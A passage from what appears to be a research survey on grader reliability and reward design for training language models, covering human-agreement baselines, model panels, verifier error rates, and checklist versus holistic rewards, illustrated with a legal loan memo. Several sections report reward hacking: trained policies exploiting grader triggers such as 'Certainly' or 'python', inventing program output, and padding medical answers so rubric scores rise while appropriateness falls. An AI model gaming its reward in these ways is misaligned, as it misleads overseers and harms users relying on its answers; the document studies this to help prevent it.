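A fairer test gives people the same advantage by measuring how well each person agrees with a pooled grade. For this held-out-human baseline, He and colleagues compare each person's ratings with the median of the others' ratings, much as *MA-Bench* did for military planners.

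Even this baseline can mislead on contested items. If a researcher keeps only memos C and D, where the lawyers split two to one, the lawyers' alpha falls to −0.11. Comparing each lawyer with the other two doesn't help, because the lawyer set aside either disagrees with both or leaves two who disagree with each other. No lawyer can therefore agree with two colleagues who share a verdict. An additional grader, human or model, could do so because that grader's verdicts weren't used to select the memos.

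The table shows alphas for GPT-4, the best grader in the original study of commit messages. Six people had rated 400 messages from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for a change.

| How far apart the six ratings were | Share of messages | GPT-4 with pooled grade | People with each other | Held-out person with pooled grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 21% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
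| One point | 29% | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

With the held-out baseline, GPT-4 scores slightly below people over all messages instead of above them, and its apparent lead on the most contested messages falls from 0.24 to 0.06, which is not statistically significant. When the researchers used three people to select the contested messages and the other three to judge agreement, the lead was only 0.03. The people's perfect scores in the first row also come from how the researchers selected the messages. When they excluded the held-out person from the selection, that person's alpha on uncontested messages fell to 0.76, but GPT-4 was still significantly worse.

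The code summaries show the selection effect more clearly. On contested summaries, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out baseline by 0.43 in judging whether a summary covered the right content. The researchers then put a person in the model's place and let the other two raters determine which summaries were contested. The person led by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo, tested the same way, led by only 0.26 and 0.30.

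Across all three datasets, the graders that the original studies rated best scored below the held-out baseline overall, although the gap for readability was not significant. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, did not consistently improve on those graders.

He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement (HCA), a single number for comparing graders. It gives most weight to items on which people agree. For each item i, let H be the average difference between two people's ratings, M the average difference between the model's rating and people's, and R the average difference between people's ratings and those of a random scorer. The random scorer picks ratings according to how common each one is, regardless of the item.

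$$\text{HCA} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - M_i)}{\sum_i w_i\,(R_i - H_i)}, \qquad w_i = \max(0,\; R_i - H_i)$$

A grader that does no better than random scoring gets 0, and one that is as close to people as they are to each other gets 1. In the paper's worked example, three people rate three items, and all ratings from 1 to 5 are equally common in the benchmark.

| People's ratings | H | R | Weight | Model's rating | M |
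|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 2.67 | 1.73 | 0 | any | – |

The numerator is 2.00 × 1.00 + 0.67 × 1.00, or 2.67, and the denominator is 2.00 × 2.00 + 0.67 × 0.67, or 4.44. Dividing them gives the model an HCA of 0.60. The third item has no effect because people disagreed with each other about it more than a random scorer would have disagreed with them.

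That weighting makes sense when people disagree because of careless mistakes. But if the third item were a loan memo that divided three careful lawyers, a model could give it any score without affecting its HCA. A developer could learn from HCA whether a verifier is reliable on routine memos, but very little about how it treats a disputed clause. He and colleagues recommend reporting results for each level of consensus alongside HCA, and keeping human review for contested items.

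### Is a panel of models better than one?

A developer might use several models from different companies as a cheap substitute for a panel of lawyers. But a vote cancels mistakes only when the voters make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven developers on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

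$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\varphi}}$$

where k is the number of models and φ̄ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors were unrelated, φ̄ would be 0 and nine models would be worth nine votes. If the models always made the same mistakes, φ̄ would be 1 and they would be worth one. Kohli measured 0.391, which makes the panel worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6.

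The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two similar datasets the panel did worse than the best model, scoring 77.7 percent against 84.2 percent and 88.7 percent against 91.2 percent. However, a developer needs correct answers to identify the best model. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors more alike.

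Kohli counts the majority label as the correct answer, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable minority views. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed. In all the tests, the models chose between a few fixed options, so the correlation between them may be different when they grade long memos.

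As in *FinResearchBench II*, a split vote is still a useful warning that the panel may be wrong. The panel was right 63.1 percent of the time when at least one model dissented and 90.9 percent when all nine agreed, so about one unanimous vote in eleven was wrong.

### Choosing a reward for contested work

One option is to **accept several answers**, as the loan memo's rubric does. One drawback is that the verifier has to recognise which readings are defensible. Another is that the reward doesn't favour the stronger of two defensible readings. Guerdan and colleagues used response sets to choose graders, not to train a policy. Lee and colleagues' finance rubrics accept several conventions, but the team didn't test them in training either.

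A developer can also **reward stated assumptions**. A memo might say that the ratio is 3.82 if the factory closure counts as one-off and 4.2 if it doesn't. Both lawyers can use that memo, and a program can check both figures. This works best when the disagreement comes from a missing fact or definition. But a model could learn to attach the same list of assumptions to every memo, so the criterion should require the memo to state which assumption would change its conclusion and explain how. Gunjal and colleagues compared different rubrics in their training experiments but did not isolate the effect of a criterion like this.

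Researchers have come closer to testing a third option, **giving contested criteria less weight**. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using two models as graders. If the graders' scores for an answer were too far apart, the training program replaced that answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. This made the answer's advantage zero, so the model being trained learned nothing from it. The table shows scores on HealthBench, the medical test, for one pair of graders.

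| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (percent) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 33.8 |
| Average of the two | 30.7 |
| Average of the two, contested answers dropped | 34.7 |

Averaging alone was worse than using the better grader. The best result was 36.4 percent, compared with 33.9 percent for the best single grader. It came from pairing DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, giving more weight to whichever was more confident, and dropping contested answers. On the science test, the gain was not statistically significant.

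The medical gain may partly reflect luck or tuning. The researchers used 1,000 of the test conversations to choose the cutoff for dropping answers. On those conversations, dropping 5 percent of answers raised the score from 31.4 to 33.0 percent, but dropping 2 percent lowered it to 27.3 and dropping 9 percent lowered it to 30.1. The experiment also dropped whole answers rather than individual criteria, and it used disagreement between models rather than experts. Liu and colleagues warn that this method could discard cases where only one grader flags a safety problem. With legal memos, it could discard the case where only one verifier flags an invented clause.

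*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method that gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts better distinguish the model's current answers. On difficult medical and science criteria, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary group-relative training. But a criterion can distinguish answers well and still divide experts, so these results don't show what happens when a developer gives contested criteria less weight.

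For the loan memo, reducing that weight would seriously weaken the incentive to improve the legal argument. The justification is the most contested criterion and carries 10 of the 20 points. Cutting it to 5 would raise the combined share of the ratio and the clause number from 30 to 40 percent of the total, so training would put more emphasis on parts that a program can already check. Lower weights make more sense when the verdicts are unreliable than when lawyers have good reasons to differ.

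Finally, a firm can **train on its own experts' preferences**, as the investment firm Bridgewater did with its investors' labels. This gives the policy a more consistent target, and the firm's clients may well want its approach to risk. But the policy also learns the firm's mistakes. The firm should first check that its own lawyers agree with each other. It could also apply its preferences to only a few criteria, such as how bold the recommendation should be, and grade the arithmetic and citations as any other firm would.

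A developer can unintentionally train a model to one person's taste. In Floro and colleagues' data, a single expert decided the official answer for every disputed pair, so the models the researchers trained on those answers were partly learning that expert's own standard.

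## How do a grader's errors change what is learned?

The effect of a grader's mistakes depends mainly on whether they follow a pattern that the model can learn, so a grader that makes many mistakes can still train a good model, and a few mistakes can be enough to ruin one. The simplest case is a grader whose mistakes are random, like a tired lawyer who occasionally ticks the wrong box.

### Random errors

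Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and the grader gives a reward of 1 or 0. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the grader accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of good answers that it rejects. A bad answer then earns a on average, and a good one earns 1 − b. The difference between them is

$$J = (1-b) - a = 1 - a - b$$

Statisticians call J Youden's index. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, good answers score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2, so J is 0.7. If the policy writes one good memo and one bad one, this grader scores the good memo higher 72 percent of the time, the bad memo higher 2 percent of the time, and the two equally 26 percent of the time. The difference between the first two figures is 70 percentage points, which also equals J.

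Suppose a grader gives each memo a reward of 1 or 0. Let a be the share of bad memos that get a 1, b the share of good memos that get a 0, and J = 1 − a − b. When J is 0, the reward doesn't distinguish good memos from bad ones on average. For example, if a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, both earn an average of 0.6. When J is negative, training makes the policy worse because bad memos earn more on average than good ones. If a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, bad memos average 0.7 and good ones average 0.5.

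Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what group-relative training does with such a grader. Because the method divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the average gap in advantage between good and bad answers is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}, \qquad q = (1-b) - Jp$$

where p is the share of the policy's answers that are bad and q is the share of all answers that the grader accepts. The standard deviation is always positive, so dividing by it never changes the direction of learning. It does change the speed, and it makes the two kinds of error unequal. The table shows the gap for two graders that both have a J of 0.3.

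| Grader | 90% of answers are bad | 10% of answers are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient (a = 0.6, b = 0.1) | 0.62 | 0.89 |
| Strict (a = 0.1, b = 0.6) | 0.89 | 0.62 |

When most answers are bad, the lenient grader accepts so many of them that only 14 percent of the answers it accepts are good, compared with 31 percent for the strict grader. False positives therefore do more harm while the policy is weak, and false negatives do more harm once it is strong.

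Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python programs while deliberately corrupting the test results. Accuracy improved when J was positive and fell when J was negative. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, that the model reached 20.8 percent accuracy when the test results were not corrupted. At a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0 percent when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 percent when most were false positives. The difference between the last two figures is small, but it is in the direction the formula predicts for a model that gets most answers wrong.

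*Rate or Fate?* predicts that as long as J is above zero, the grader's errors affect only how fast the policy learns, and the policy eventually gets everything right. This assumes that errors depend only on whether an answer is good, that the policy already writes a good answer now and then, and that nothing holds it close to a reference copy of the model. Many training methods penalise drift from a reference copy, and the policy then settles at a level of accuracy that depends on J.

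Learning "eventually" can also take a long time. In the theory, cutting the share of bad answers tenfold late in training takes about three times as many steps if the grader never rejects a good answer, and about ten times as many if it sometimes does. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained small Qwen models on school mathematics with a corrupted reward, and the loss of accuracy persisted even with much more computing power. That extra power went into generating more answers per question, so the result doesn't show what longer training would have done. But if the delay is long enough, a lab with a limited budget will have to stop training before the model catches up.

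### How much random error can training tolerate?

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) also trained models to write Python. Each problem had three tests, which work much like the criteria of a rubric. In the main experiment, the researchers sometimes reversed the results for all the answers to a problem at once, so passes became fails and vice versa. This reverses the sign of each advantage. If it happens 20 percent of the time, the average advantage is 60 percent of its normal size (0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6).

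An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than one percentage point when the grader's error rate was 20 percent or lower, and about two points at 30 percent. It did much worse at 40 percent. These estimates are rough because the validation set had only 90 problems. At a 20 percent error rate, the plausible range ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Errors at the same rate did not always do the same amount of damage. The next table shows the final scores of two models when 10 percent of results were wrong, with the errors arranged in four ways.

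| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a problem | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test, for every answer to a problem | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

When a grader's errors reverse all the grades in a group of answers together, the group's ranking is either fully correct or fully inverted, and the correct rankings outnumber the inverted ones. Errors in grading individual answers seem to be worse, because they scramble the ranking within a group. However, several of the scores behind this comparison come from a single training run.

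Gupta and Joshi cite this paper as advising developers to avoid false positives first. According to its current version, the experiments can't support that preference. When a grader makes the same kind of mistake on every answer in a group, all the answers get the same reward and the policy learns nothing from them, whether the mistakes are false positives or false negatives.

Tolerance of grading errors also depends on the model being trained. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with rewards reversed for 40 percent of the questions scored 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9 percent when trained with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when the rewards for 30 percent of the questions were reversed, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower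 learning.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the tests with language models that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter grader, the policy's score rose from 0.487 to a final 0.869. With a 4-billion-parameter grader, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the reward from the grader kept rising. Both graders accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted more wrong results than the larger one. Each result comes from one run, and the researchers did not establish why the smaller grader failed. One would expect the reward to rise as the score fell if the policy had learned to trigger the grader's mistakes.

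### Errors that follow a pattern

An error is systematic if it depends on the question or on how the answer is written, as well as on whether the answer is good. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They started with a checker that was always right, added one kind of error at a time, and trained two small models. The accuracy figures in this table are from Gupta and Joshi. Training with the correct checker reached 85.6 percent accuracy.

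| Error added to the checker | What happened to the policy |
|---|---|
| Random false positives or false negatives | Learned more slowly, usually to a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Dropped the format, then learned normally |
| Accepts near misses | Improved, then stalled |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stalled at 64.3 percent |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapsed to 0.6 percent |

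Systematic false negatives did fairly little harm because the policy could avoid them. When the checker rejected correct answers in English, the policy switched to answering in Chinese.

With the near misses, learning stalled because after about 50 steps the checker was accepting almost every answer, right or wrong, which left hardly any difference in reward to learn from. A similar tolerance would be a serious problem for the loan memo. A checker that accepts any ratio within 10 percent of 4.2 would also accept 3.82, even though one of those figures breaches the agreement and the other complies with it.

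The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the model wrote different things after them. It followed "Certainly" with its usual working, which remained mostly correct. After "python", it began to write something that looked like a program and then invented the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.05 instead of 79.64. A legal verifier might similarly overrate memos that open with a summary, which is harmless in itself, or memos that quote the contract at length, which could displace the argument.

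Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the policy already used the trigger and how much extra reward it earned by using it. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth learning. The checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. Training could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start, because the policy then learned to produce more of them. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer caused training to collapse, while one that accepted them on both sides made more errors but only caused training to stall. Presumably the one-sided checker rewarded the policy for drifting in one direction away from the correct answer.

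A systematic false positive does no such harm if the policy never learns to exploit it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that were too easy to pass. These tests inflated the reward during training but did not change accuracy on new problems, and the share of undeserved reward did not grow. Still, close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs.

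### Wrong answer keys

The title of Zhu and Kang (2026), *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, contradicts the reassuring title of the paper by Plesner and colleagues. Earlier research had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answer keys did almost as well as one trained on correct keys. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of those supposedly wrong keys and found that 8 were right. They removed 16.4 percent of the data and trained a Qwen mathematics model on the remaining 12,769 problems, using that model's own wrong answers as the keys.

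On three sets of competition problems, a model trained on wrong answer keys scored 8.5 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The drop in score grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10 percent were wrong to 9.8 when all were.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they study different errors. If the answer key is wrong for three questions in ten, the checker always rejects the correct answer to those three and always accepts one particular mistake, so J is negative on them and 1 on the other seven. The average J across all ten still looks good, at about 0.7, but group-relative training only compares answers to the same question, so every update on those three pushes the policy toward the mistake. Plesner and colleagues instead drew new errors each time a problem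 came up in training, so a push in the wrong direction was usually followed by a correct one the next time.

Real checkers' errors also tend to cluster by question. Gupta and Joshi's *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined 24,998 groups of eight answers and reports a correlation of 0.53 between errors on answers to the same question, although some of that correlation may arise because certain questions are harder to grade.

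Zhu and Kang's second experiment, which is closer to office work, trained models to turn plain-language questions into database queries. People make mistakes when writing these queries because the question is ambiguous or the data are complicated. The researchers checked 600 human-written examples and corrected 62 percent of them. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5 to 12 percent lower. A legal answer key based on a court ruling that is later overturned would contain this kind of error, and would be wrong in the same way every time the question came up in training.

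### Is there a minimum accuracy?

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested in *VerifyBench* how well graders judge whether an answer matches a reference. They then used five of the graders to train the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. Gupta and Joshi interpret the results as showing an accuracy threshold. Language-model graders that were at most 81 percent accurate left the Qwen model worse than before training, and those that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it.

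That line is based on four language-model graders, with accuracies of 61, 81, 92 and 95 percent, and nobody tested a grader between 81 and 92 percent. Yan and colleagues plot the results as curves and say only that weak graders "may even degrade" the policy. Their fifth grader, a rule-based program, scored 67 percent overall but 86 percent on numerical answers and 52 percent on text, so its overall score is a poor guide to its value in mathematics training.

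The result would be surprising if the graders' errors were random. Half of the answers in VerifyBench are correct, so J equals twice the accuracy minus 1, and an accuracy of 81 percent gives a J of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only slow learning. Either the errors followed a pattern, or the grader was less accurate on the policy's answers than on the benchmark's. Yan and colleagues also built a harder test from answers on which strong graders disagreed. The grader with 81 percent accuracy judged 51.5 percent of these correctly, while rejecting every answer would have scored 71 percent.

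A developer can't use 81 percent as a pass mark for legal graders. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, pairs of attorneys agreed on about 83 percent of criteria, so a grader that copied one attorney exactly would appear only about 83 percent accurate when checked against another. A developer can count a mathematics grader's errors against a correct answer, but lawyers may disagree about whether a verdict on a disputed clause is correct or a false positive.

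### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows a and b, simple arithmetic can remove random errors from the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, call one version the backward correction. It replaces the grader's reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, an accepted answer gets 1.14 and a rejected one gets −0.29. On average, a good answer then earns 1 (0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29) and a bad one earns 0. Individual rewards become more erratic, especially when J is small. When J is 0.1, the formula multiplies every difference in reward by ten.

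*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) points out that group-relative training cancels this correction, because the correction only shifts and rescales the rewards. Developers therefore have to apply it after calculating the advantages.

Cai and colleagues' second version, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate, so it suits rule-based checkers, whose main fault is rejecting correct answers. A developer can estimate the rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model. When the researchers added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

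Neither version can fix errors concentrated in particular memos or questions, because both use only average error rates. Suppose a verifier accepts any memo that mentions "customary market practice" but otherwise makes no mistakes, and 2 percent of bad memos contain the phrase at the start of training. Then the false positive rate a is 0.02 and the false negative rate b is 0. The backward correction gives an accepted memo a reward of (1 − 0.02) / 0.98, which is 1, so a bad memo with the phrase still earns full reward. The corrections also fail when answer keys are wrong, because questions with wrong keys need the reward reversed and the corrections treat every question alike. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction did no better than ordinary training when half the keys were wrong. Gupta and Joshi add that it failed even when given the true error rates, and that nobody has tested either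 correction on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

### From mathematics and code to legal and financial work

Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most used mathematics, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because some of its models seem to improve almost regardless of the reward, so almost any grader used to train them can look good enough. One Qwen mathematics model gained 21.4 points on a standard test when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 when they were correct. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The test may have been in the Qwen model's training data. The model could reproduce the rest of 54.6 percent of the problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model.

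A grader can have a high J when all criteria are pooled and still be useless on each one. In the test by Drozdov and colleagues, the error rates of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro imply fairly high pooled J values of about 0.73 and 0.77, if the attorneys' majority was right. But the useless grader described earlier, which marks every routine criterion met and every demanding one unmet without reading the answer, would have a pooled J of 0.79 and a J of 0 on each criterion.

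Legal graders' errors are also unlikely to be random. Models tend to confuse similar legal concepts, and Kohli found that nine models shared so many mistakes that their votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. The most reassuring experiments, which used random errors, are therefore the least relevant to the loan memo.

Even random errors would change what the policy learns from the memo's rubric. Suppose the verifier has a J of 0.5 on the justification, worth 10 points, while a program checks the ratio, worth 4 points, without error. A good justification then raises the expected score by 5 points instead of 10, and a correct ratio still raises it by 4. The lawyer who wrote the rubric wanted the justification to count 2.5 times as much as the ratio, but it counts only 1.25 times as much in the reward the policy learns from.

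The theory of Rad and colleagues also predicts that, when a question has several defensible answers, even a perfect grader will train a policy to give only the one it favoured at the start. If the policy initially recommended a waiver in 60 percent of its good memos and reporting 3.82 in the other 40 percent, it would come to recommend the waiver every time, although the rubric gives both full marks. This result applies to the simplified model, without the penalty for drifting from a reference copy, and nobody has tested it on legal advice.

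The paraphrase test that Nagl recommends can also reveal systematic errors before training. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a version for mathematics, where any rejected rewrite is certainly a correct answer marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four versions of common checkers accepted 54 to 95 percent of such rewrites.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. For the loan memo, lawyers could grade a small sample at each point and calculate a and b separately for the justification. If a rises while b stays the same, the policy has probably found a kind of bad argument that the verifier accepts.

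## Is it safer to grade the whole answer or separate criteria?

A verifier can give the loan memo one overall grade, or it can mark each criterion separately and have a program add up the points. Separate marks make the reward less sensitive to a single grading mistake, because a wrong verdict on one of five equally weighted criteria changes the reward by only a fifth of the maximum. But they also give incomplete memos partial credit, so a policy can learn to meet the easy criteria and skip the hard ones.

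### Partial credit and random error

Dash and colleagues, who work at the AI company Cohere, worked out when the benefit outweighs the cost. In their method, Soft-RLVR, a language model turns each prompt into a checklist of K requirements, a verifier marks each one met or unmet, and the reward is the share marked met. With $y_k$ equal to 1 if the answer really meets requirement k and 0 if not, they define

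$$S = \prod_{k=1}^{K} y_k, \qquad \bar S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k, \qquad \Delta = \bar S - S$$

Strict success, S, is 1 if the answer meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. S̄ is partial credit, and the relaxation gap, Δ, is partial credit minus strict success. A memo that meets all five of its criteria has no gap, while one that meets four has a strict success of 0, partial credit of 0.8 and a gap of 0.8.

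The theorem takes strict success as the ideal reward and asks which grader's training updates come closer to the ideal ones, measured by average squared error. For an incomplete answer, the ideal reward is 0. A holistic grader that wrongly passes a share A of such answers has an average squared error of A. A checklist grader with a false-positive rate of a and a false-negative rate of b on each criterion gives an average reward of a + JΔ, where J is again 1 − a − b. Its squared error is the square of that average plus the random variation around it. A single yes-or-no verdict has a variance of at most 1/4, and averaging K independent verdicts divides this by K. The checklist therefore comes at least as close to the ideal whenever

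$$(a + J\Delta)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le A$$

For a complete answer, it is enough that b is no higher than the holistic grader's own false-negative rate.

Suppose the memo has five equally weighted criteria, and the verifier is right 90 percent of the time whether or not a criterion is met. Then a and b are each 0.1, and J is 0.8. The table shows how often a holistic grader must wrongly pass an incomplete memo before the checklist is the better choice.

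| Criteria met | Average checklist reward | Needed for the guarantee | Actual break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 0.74 | 60% | 57% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.58 | 39% | 35% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.42 | 23% | 19% |
| 1 of 5 | 0.26 | 12% | 9% |

If a memo fails just one criterion, the guarantee holds only if the holistic grader is very poor and wrongly passes about 60 percent of such memos. If a memo meets only one criterion, a false-pass rate of about 12 percent is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it assumes the largest possible variance, which is 0.05 for five criteria. At 90 percent accuracy the variance is only 0.018, which gives the lower figures in the last column. On complete memos the checklist does much better, with a squared error of 0.028 compared with 0.1 for a holistic grader with the same false-negative rate.

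Adding criteria reduces the variance but not the undeserved credit. A memo that misses one of ten criteria earns more than a memo that misses one of five, and the guarantee then holds only if the holistic grader wrongly passes 70 percent of such memos. The variance also falls less if the verifier's errors on different criteria tend to occur together. If those errors had a correlation of 0.5, the variance for five criteria would be 0.054, three times as high as with independent errors.

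The theorem may overstate the harm of partial credit for a task like the loan memo. It counts every point given to an incomplete memo as an error, but a memo that omits only the clause number is nearly as useful as a complete one. Rewarding only complete memos would also give group-relative training little to learn from. If the policy met each of five criteria half the time, independently, only one memo in 32 would be complete, and about 60 percent of groups of 16 would contain no complete memo.

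### Do checklists train better models?

Dash and colleagues tested their method on instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three bullet points. Their method used the program only to score the trained models, not to train them. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the checklists, most of them five to eight items long, and two open-weight OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, verified the answers. On IFEval, a test of 541 such instructions, a small Cohere model improved from 73.9 percent to 84.2 percent with the smaller verifier and to 85.0 percent with the larger one. Training on the program's results instead gave 88.9 percent.

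Both the checklist and the verifier mattered. The next table shows IFEval scores from shorter runs.

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as verifier |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Using checklists written by DeepSeek-R1 instead of the untrained policy added 7.3 points with the smaller verifier and 3.0 with the larger one. Poor checklists included requirements that weren't in the instruction, such as whether the response was engaging, or combined several requirements in one item. When the untrained policy was the verifier, even DeepSeek-R1's checklists produced no improvement.

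The researchers also trained with a single verdict on the whole answer. With GPT-OSS-20B, the checklist scored 84.2 percent, compared with 80.8 percent for the single verdict. With GPT-OSS-120B, the single verdict scored 85.6 percent and the checklist 85.0, a negligible difference given that each figure is the best of several runs. These results fit the theory's prediction that separate criteria help most when the grader's overall judgement is poor.

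However, the theory explains less of this result than it seems to. Dash and colleagues report that 81.5 percent of answers satisfied a related condition, which compares only the two graders' average errors. With GPT-OSS-120B, the false-positive rate for single requirements was just 0.3 percentage points lower than the rate for whole answers. Because the margin is so small, the condition can hold only for answers that met every requirement or none. The condition therefore did not cover partly successful answers, the only ones for which partial credit is a risk, yet the training still worked.

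Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared checklists with preference reward models in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*. They had a policy write two answers to each of 130,000 user requests and used each kind of grader to pick the better one. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to favour the chosen answers. The checklist grader was a 72-billion-parameter model that scored each item from 0 to 100, with help from programs where an item allowed it. The first three tests in the table measure how well a model follows detailed instructions, and the last two measure general usefulness.

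| Grader used in training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| 72B model, one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| 72B model, checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

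Only training with the checklist improved every score. Yet the reward models were more accurate on most of RewardBench, which tests whether a grader can pick the better of two answers. One of them, Skywork, was right on 98.1 percent of the reasoning comparisons, while the checklist grader was right on 88.5 percent. So a grader's accuracy on such a benchmark is a poor guide to how well it trains a model. Skywork still trained the better model on both general tests, and the checklist had an advantage on the other three because they reward meeting a list of requirements. The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, where the same model graded the answers with and without a checklist.

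In early experiments, training with checklists also sometimes led the model to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one requirement to every checklist and gave it the highest possible weight. Under this requirement, the response must address the request directly, in a suitable tone, without excessive or off-topic material.

### How easy points make up for a fatal omission

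A weighted sum lets success on one criterion compensate for failure on another. Under the loan memo's rubric, a memo with an excellent justification and nothing else earns 10 of the 20 points, a reward of 0.5. A memo that computes the ratio, warns about the lenders, names the clause and puts its recommendation first, but omits the justification, gets the same reward, although it gives the client no reason to rely on its figure.

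Raising the justification to 11 points would put the justified memo slightly ahead, at 0.52 to 0.48. But the other points would still be much easier to earn, and a policy raises its average reward fastest by earning the easiest points. This fix also works for only one criterion per rubric, since two can't each be worth more than half the points.

A criterion can also count for less than its nominal weight, either because the verifier makes random errors or because it scores good and bad work too similarly. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that even a verifier that correctly tells good work from bad may leave a smaller gap between their scores on some criteria than on others. For example, if justification were worth 10 points and the verifier scored good justifications 0.7 and poor ones 0.4, replacing a poor justification with a good one would earn only 3 points.

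*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures the damage in medicine. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions, using a weighted sum over rubrics of about 20 to 30 criteria. They scored its answers on HealthBench in two ways. Coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation, which are similar to the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

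Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Another answer ran for 2,165 characters before advising the user to call 911.

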